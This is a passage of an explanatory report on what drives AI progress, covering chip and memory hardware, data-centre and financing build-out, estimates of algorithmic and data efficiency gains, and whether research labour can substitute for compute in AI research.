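Much of the gain in speed comes from chip design. Designers fit more transistors on each chip, specialise the circuits for the multiplications that AI models need, and use numbers with fewer digits, which are quicker to multiply. Value for money improves more slowly than speed. AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

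A chip has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory as it writes an answer, so the speed of the memory often limits how fast the answer appears. To speed this up, manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. By Epoch AI's count in May 2026, this memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

Networking matters because a frontier model is too large for one chip. Thousands of chips each hold part of the model or process part of the text, and they must constantly exchange results. Faster links reduce the time chips sit idle. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so counting operations alone may understate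 how much hardware is improving for agents.

Power delivery and cooling determine how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that a data centre run by a company such as Google or Amazon needs 1.2 watts at peak for every watt that reaches the computers, while other operators need 1.4. With a one-gigawatt grid connection, the more efficient site could supply 833 megawatts to its computers and the less efficient one 714, so the more efficient site could do 17 per cent more computing.

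AI has contributed modestly to chip design so far. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the components on several generations of its chips, although other researchers dispute how much it improves on conventional software. AlphaEvolve, the system that sped up part of Gemini's training, also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. Such gains arrive slowly because a new design has to be tested, manufactured and installed, which can take years. AI can help much sooner by improving the code that runs on existing chips.

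### The scale of the build-out

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet are the four largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. Their capital spending, on long-lasting buildings and equipment, rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). They spent another $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 93 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The plans listed in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* come to about $745 billion for all of 2026.

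Not all of this spending goes on AI chips. Amazon also builds warehouses, and some of the money pays for land, leases and power contracts for data centres that will open later. A year's spending is therefore an imperfect guide to the computing power researchers have that year.

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. xAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts of electricity on average, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

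By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, since installation takes months. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, which is slower than the historical growth in training compute.

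### How capability pays for more chips

A more capable model attracts customers, and the revenue pays for more chips, which help produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can raise capabilities even if algorithms don't improve, although they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

AI companies can invest before their revenue arrives because investors will lend against the revenue they expect. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

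In the largest part, investment funds and banks committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

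Broadcom's promise made the borrowing cheaper. Most of the supported debt carries 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without support carries 8.5 per cent. On the $24 billion at the lower rate, the difference is $660 million a year, though this is partly because the unsupported lenders are also repaid last. A similar arrangement backed by Google raised about $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

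Lending money for AI computing looks like a good bet so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre, from its competitor xAI.

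This way of raising money favours a few firms. The cost of training a frontier model doesn't depend on how many people use it, so the companies with the most customers can afford the largest runs. Lenders also want a rich backer, and few companies of Broadcom's or Google's size have a reason to support an AI developer. A new company with equally good researchers might still be unable to borrow $35 billion.

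Ownership of the hardware is concentrated too. The four hyperscalers and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Among the frontier developers, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the world's total. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems and other workloads, so the leading developers can still get more computing power by taking a larger share.

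### When a smaller run produces a better model

GPT-5 seems to contradict the idea that compute drives progress. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, a clearly more capable model, that August. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either, but *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces figures from Epoch AI's database, gives estimates of about 4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-4.5 and about 6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, roughly a sixth as many. Even if these estimates were off by a factor of two or three, GPT-5 would probably still have used less compute.

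The comparison does refute a simple version of the claim, that the model with the largest training run is always the best. OpenAI had found better uses for its compute than more pre-training. A smaller model needs less compute for each attempt at a problem during reinforcement learning, and less to run when it reasons at length.

OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its total computing power roughly quadrupled. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all of the rest went to experiments. The size of a final run is therefore probably a poor guide to total compute, and GPT-5's smaller run is compatible with the claim that a company's total compute drives its progress.

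It doesn't prove that claim either, since OpenAI's staff, revenue and stock of ideas were growing too. The comparison within the Llama and Qwen families is cleaner evidence, because compute was nearly the only thing that varied.

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Much of the reduction came from using fewer parameters on each token, which lowers training compute under the 6ND rule. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, while DeepSeek V3 used only 37 billion of its 671 billion.

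Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that such a saving was not highly unusual, since the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance had been falling about threefold a year. At that rate a tenfold saving would take about two years, but the two models came out only five months apart. Llama was probably inefficient for its time, so comparing the two overstates DeepSeek's efficiency gain.

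Epoch AI expects cheap models to strengthen the case for buying chips, because companies want better capabilities than they already have and DeepSeek's main innovations should also improve the largest models. A developer with ten times DeepSeek's compute can adopt the same methods and get a better model than DeepSeek's. Efficiency also makes AI affordable for more jobs. In mid-2026, demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the price of renting chips had risen about 30 per cent that year.

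American spending on computing rose for decades as computers became cheaper, reached about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000 and then declined relative to the economy. Demand for AI chips could follow a similar path if most users come to find existing models good enough, because further gains in efficiency would then reduce the number of chips needed. AI agents have a much larger market than personal computers did, but only if they are reliable enough for employers to use them in place of paid labour.

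### What could slow the growth

Power is the most visible limit. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, and all of it were in the United States, OpenAI alone would need power equal to nearly 3 per cent of the 427 gigawatts of demand that *Power & grid demand* records across seven American grid operators. The country could probably generate that much more electricity, but getting it to a particular site on time is difficult, which is why land with a large grid connection and the necessary permits is so valuable. Anthropic is working with several developers on its five new data centres so that all five can be built at once.

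Memory chips may be a tighter limit, because only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make them in large volumes. Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine. The shortage limits how many AI agents can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at a time if they all used frontier models.

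Of the possible limits, the evidence conflicts most on capital. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but it relied mainly on one borrowing deal by Anthropic, the fastest-growing company in the industry. By November, investors were more nervous. The four hyperscalers and Oracle had spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a Bank of America survey that month, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Customers seemed calmer. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed in the summer planned to reduce their AI budget.

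Even without a financial scare, the present pace can't last long. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. From then on, their computing power could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that would mean over $4 trillion in 2029, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already begun to speed up economic growth considerably.

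Progress would continue even if spending on chips stopped rising, because companies would still add new and better chips each year.

Whitfill and colleagues have estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves through experiments that also need compute. A company that buys fewer chips therefore has smaller training runs and makes fewer discoveries. METR's time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates for years, and the model implies that the two rates are proportional. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, the time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

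They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. If the historical trend continued, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent success in 2029. With the slowdown, that would happen in 2033. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

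The delays could be even longer. In the Llama and Qwen data, the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven. They don't regard evidence from two model families as decisive, and the estimate is too sensitive to this slight levelling-off to be relied on for exact dates.

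The forecast also predates the acceleration of 2026. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so the forecast started from too slow a trend. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast's assumption that progress can speed up only when compute does. Whitfill and colleagues chose that assumption for simplicity and say that it excludes an acceleration driven by software alone. When they added human researchers to their model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent. But their calculation used a growth rate of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff, and a company can add AI agents much faster than that.

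## How much progress comes from better algorithms and data

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020. Epoch AI points out that it does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The improvement must have come from better training data or better algorithms, meaning the methods for building and training a model.

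Researchers measure improvements in algorithms and data by the compute they save. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If last year's methods needed 10^25 operations to reach some score and this year's need 2 × 10^24, efficiency has risen fivefold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a run of 10^25 operations with this year's methods is equivalent to a run of 5 × 10^25 with last year's.

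The term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because most estimates of it also include the effect of better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "software" to cover both algorithms and data.

### What compute leaves unexplained

Nobody outside the AI companies can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers estimate how much of the growth in capability came from compute and attribute the rest to algorithms and data.

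In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this with an early version of the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 points a year on that scale. To find out how much compute contributes, the researchers compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, much as Whitfill and colleagues did for their forecast of slower compute growth. On average, capability rose by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute increased.

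In a simplified version of the study's calculation, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to its historical rate. This adds 0.168 × ln 4.5 = 0.25 points, leaving 0.30 of the 0.55 points for algorithms and data. Gaining those 0.30 points from compute alone would take e^(0.30/0.168), or about six times as much compute. Efficiency must therefore have improved about sixfold a year, which matches the study's central estimate.

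The answer depends heavily on the figure of 0.168. In the Llama 3.1 family the figure was only 0.12. At that value, compute would add 0.18 points and leave 0.37 unexplained, which implies that efficiency improves about 20-fold a year. With the Llama 2 figure of 0.20, it improves less than fourfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

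### How fast efficiency has improved

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard collections of text. The paper fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training text counts for more every year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year.

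Whitfill and colleagues also estimated a gain of about threefold a year. Scher (2025) looked for the models that reached each of several capability levels with the least training compute, and found a median gain of 16-fold a year. Epoch AI reviewed all of these estimates in February 2026, and its best guess was tenfold.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
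| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× | Statistical model, mostly of pre-training |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Combined benchmark scores |
| Scher | 16× | 2–200×, around an overall guess of 20× | Cheapest models at a fixed capability |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Judgement, covering all stages of training |

The figures of 3, 6 and 10 are not fully independent, because Anson Ho is the lead author of both studies and also wrote Epoch AI's review. The increase is therefore partly due to one researcher changing his mind. He says his guess could change from one day to the next.

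The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Those based on text prediction miss most of what post-training adds, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues deliberately left post-training out of their 2024 estimate. Their estimate would therefore include none of the gain of about tenfold that Epoch AI credits to early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. Benchmarks capture such gains, but developers can also raise scores by preparing models for the tests, so estimates based on benchmarks may be too high.

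The statistical estimates are also fragile. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of progress might be up to nine times slower. Estimates based on a few models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

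Efficiency has probably been improving several-fold a year. Quite different methods give estimates in that range, but the evidence doesn't show whether the yearly gain is closer to threefold or tenfold.

### Old capabilities and new ones

Scher's figure is high partly because it measures how quickly the computing power needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. A company at the frontier needs to know how quickly better methods will improve on the best existing models, and that rate can be very different.

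Distillation can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which takes much less compute than learning the same skills from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute. The apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

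Suppose one company spends 10^26 operations to reach a new level of capability. A year later, a competitor gets there with a sixteenth of the compute through distillation, which means training on the first company's outputs. The first company can't use the same method to make its next run sixteen times as effective, because it has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI acknowledges that the idea of effective compute partly fails in such cases. But distillation can't fully explain the high estimates, since some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

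A more extreme case of catching up is nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code better suited to the chips, and 8 from better data.

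These factors are rough guesses, chosen to be consistent with the total, but they show how costs can fall dramatically without dramatic progress in algorithms. A factor of 5 over seven years is only about 26 per cent a year.

### Dividing the growth between algorithms and compute

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold (3 × 4.5). Because the two factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10 and that of 4.5 is 1.50, so algorithms contribute 1.10 out of 2.60, or about 42 per cent.

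The result is similar over a longer period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that better algorithms had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as multiplying training compute by about 22,000, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. Together these factors multiplied effective compute by 22 billion, with algorithms accounting for 42 per cent of the logarithmic growth. When the same paper instead compares how much each factor reduced the models' prediction errors, the share due to algorithms is only 5 to 40 per cent.

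With the more recent estimates, algorithms and data contribute more to progress than compute does. They account for 54 per cent of it if efficiency improves sixfold a year and 60 per cent if it improves tenfold. At the ends of Epoch AI's range, their share would be 32 per cent (twofold) and 72 per cent (50-fold).

Better algorithms may save a different proportion of compute in a small training run than in a large one. If so, the 42 per cent figure does not show that progress would continue at 42 per cent of its present rate if companies stopped increasing their training compute.

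### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first asked which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain. In a series of ablations, they replaced one component at a time in a small modern language model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

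The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the weights after each batch of text, and the way the model represents word order. Each improvement saved less than half of the compute, and changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments at each stage of training, made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the basic design, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over a typical model from before 2017, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

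Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data (about threefold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold), and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters on each token (about twofold). This brought the total to only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. Before 2017 the leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text in order and keep a running memory of it. The Transformer, introduced that year, relies on attention instead. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19 per cent of the Transformer's avoidable loss but only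 14 per cent of the LSTM's.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The projected gap is 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. A Transformer with its newer components replaced by 2017 versions improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so those smaller inventions seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

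The other gain that grew with scale came from the Chinchilla study of 2022, which corrected earlier advice on how to use additional compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had recommended putting most of it into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's advice would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text, whereas the Chinchilla study recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 in a run of 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23.

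*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a plausible explanation for the two-year delay. The mistake hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

Gundlach and colleagues projected all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Projected gain in efficiency | Share of the logarithmic gain |
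|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate, and two changes account for 88 per cent of it. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 operations, the same advances might give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

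The experiments were very small: the final runs took three days on eight older-generation GPUs, and the conclusions about 2023 require extending the trends across roughly five orders of magnitude. Even with the small-scale results held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold if the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's rates of improvement were 25 per cent smaller or larger. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

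The total of 3,360 is therefore unreliable. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported, because Gundlach and colleagues observed it within the range they tested. The two scale-dependent changes also accounted for most of the gain in all their sensitivity tests.

### Why some algorithmic progress needs more compute

If nobody had invented anything after the Transformer but developers had kept increasing their training compute 4.1-fold a year, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have risen by about 63 per cent a year, on Gundlach and colleagues' projections. This is because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute. The models' efficiency relative to another Transformer wouldn't have risen at all.

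Even in a world with no new algorithms, the usual calculation, with the LSTM as the baseline, would credit algorithms with about 26 per cent of the growth in effective compute. This "algorithmic" growth would stop if developers stopped increasing their compute. Some of the 42 per cent in the earlier example may be of this kind. That part depends on both the invention and the larger budget, so any formula that assigns it to just one of them is arbitrary.

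The benefit of a better algorithm depends on the scale of training, so organizations of different sizes gain different amounts from the same published method. An idea that saves a university laboratory a fifth of its compute might save a frontier company three quarters.

One reply is that the industry's history is a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Developers expected to train ever larger models, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at scale. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for other improvements and found more of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that each increase in compute may make the advantages of new methods large enough to notice. Companies that stopped scaling at a very high level of compute could still have many such methods left to find.

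Forethought thinks the finding could lower or raise estimates of future progress at fixed compute. The case for lowering them seems stronger because it rests on measured gains, while the case for raising them depends on a guess about how many methods remain undiscovered.

Another reply is that the study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, since a model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and small models solve too few. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Forethought also notes that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs may depend on scale. Two other studies estimated that gain at sevenfold at 10^22 operations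 and 20-fold at 10^20, much more than the constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues included in their total.

Scale can't explain all of the progress. Epoch AI observes that models improved considerably in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### How much comes from better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the progress forecasters attribute to algorithms comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model whose design and training setup he considers practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 does far better on the usual tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

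Developers spend heavily on such material. In 2025 Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written examples and ratings, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers also buy copies of websites and other software for agents to practise in. The amount spent doesn't measure how much capability the material adds. Millidge says his claim rests mainly on experience in the field.

He also suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, though no benchmark tests this. Some of the gain from better data may come from shifting effort towards the skills that developers measure. This is still progress if those skills are the useful ones, but it isn't a general improvement in how efficiently models learn.

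Millidge proposed settling the matter by training old and new model designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on combinations of seven published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's, and seven public text datasets from the same years. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

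Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But the savings in compute overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. Multiplying the separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives about 44-fold, whereas moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

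The experiment seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who allowed only about a threefold gain for data and attributed most progress to the Transformer. Two differences between the studies explain much of the conflict. Patel and Han's earliest recipe already used a Transformer, so their experiment leaves out the largest algorithmic gain. Gundlach and colleagues judged models by how well they predicted ordinary web text, which is a poor way to detect data that teaches a model to answer questions. Both results could be right if the Transformer accounted for most progress before 2019 and better data has contributed more since then.

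Neither result can safely be applied to frontier models. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and mediocre text. A developer that filters too strictly has to reuse the remaining text many times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that claims it's best not to filter at all with enough compute. Most of the collections in the experiment were also selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much better they can get.

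The experiment may also undervalue work on algorithms. Patel and Han point out that many improvements to models were meant to keep long training runs stable or let them use more chips, and measuring the compute saved in small runs barely captures these benefits. Some of the progress usually credited to compute was therefore possible only because of better algorithms.

Future gains from data will depend on sources other than the existing web, such as expert-written examples, artificial text and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han tested none of these. Agents could probably help improve such data, because they can score each change to a dataset by training a small model on the changed version, although that takes compute.

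## Whether more research labour can make up for limited computing power

Testing most ideas for improving a model, such as changes to its training data, requires a training run. If agents let researchers do ten times as much work but the company gets no additional chips, each idea has to wait longer for a test or be tested in a smaller run. How much faster the research goes depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

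### Why ideas need experiments

Nobody can reliably work out on paper whether a change to a large neural network will help. Suppose the team from the attention project has ten versions of a change it wants to make to a model whose final training run will cost $100 million. Training a trial model at a thousandth of the final scale costs $100,000, so testing all ten versions costs $1 million. Three look promising, and testing them at a hundredth of the scale costs another $3 million. Testing the best one at a tenth of the scale costs $10 million more. If ten teams did this, the company would spend $140 million on experiments, more than on the final run.

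The last test uses the most computing power and is the hardest to skip, since a change that helps a small model can harm a large one or make no difference to it. For example, the change may make long runs unstable, or teach the small model something that a larger one would have learned anyway. Developers look for a steady trend across several sizes, but the trend may not hold at the next size up.

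Agents could write the code for all ten trial models in an afternoon. They could also propose a hundred versions instead of ten, but the first round of tests would then cost $10 million.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It counted the runs behind models that OpenAI released or announced, and put total spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion. That total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last quarter. It also depends on a guess that OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over two years.

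The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining all the low figures gives $130 million, and all the high ones $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so final runs very likely took a minority of the compute, but the 10 per cent figure is only approximate.

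Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026).

| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
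| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

Only part of the remaining money went to experiments. Some paid for generating training data and for models that the companies never released. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

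No comparable breakdown exists for 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to its IPO prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers took at most 27 per cent, and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't divide that sum further. Agents now use some of the compute that could otherwise go to experiments, and at OpenAI their share of research compute has been growing very fast.

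### Measuring how well labour replaces compute

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more research labour produces 0.5 per cent more research with the same experiments, the elasticity of research with respect to labour is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles the output, each input's elasticity equals its share of the company's spending.

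If research labour increases greatly, each additional researcher may add less as experiments become scarce. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input, here labour, can replace another, here computing power. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that a cost-minimising company uses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At σ = 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels.

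Economists often use a production function in which σ stays constant. With equal weights on labour (L) and experiments (E), research output (R) is:

R = [½L^ρ + ½E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In this example, L, E and R all start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × E), so ten times the labour multiplies research by √10, or about 3.16. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2/(1/L + 1/E). Ten times the labour then multiplies research by 2/1.1, or about 1.82. R can't exceed 2 however large L becomes, because 1/E stays at 1.

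| Elasticity of substitution | Research with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.77 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of 0.7 comes from a study of American manufacturing, which Epoch AI used to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop AI research from accelerating. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives estimates of about 0.45 to 0.87 for the wider economy but questions whether they apply to AI research. The estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making workers smarter. AI researchers can also try ideas on smaller models, which has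 no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

Forethought thinks the most likely range for AI research is 0.83 to 1, partly because it finds it implausible that unlimited expert labour would raise the pace of research less than tenfold. That judgement is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could reject it.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. Compute and research labour are good substitutes if the companies responded by giving each researcher far more compute, and poor substitutes if they kept the ratio of compute to researchers nearly fixed.

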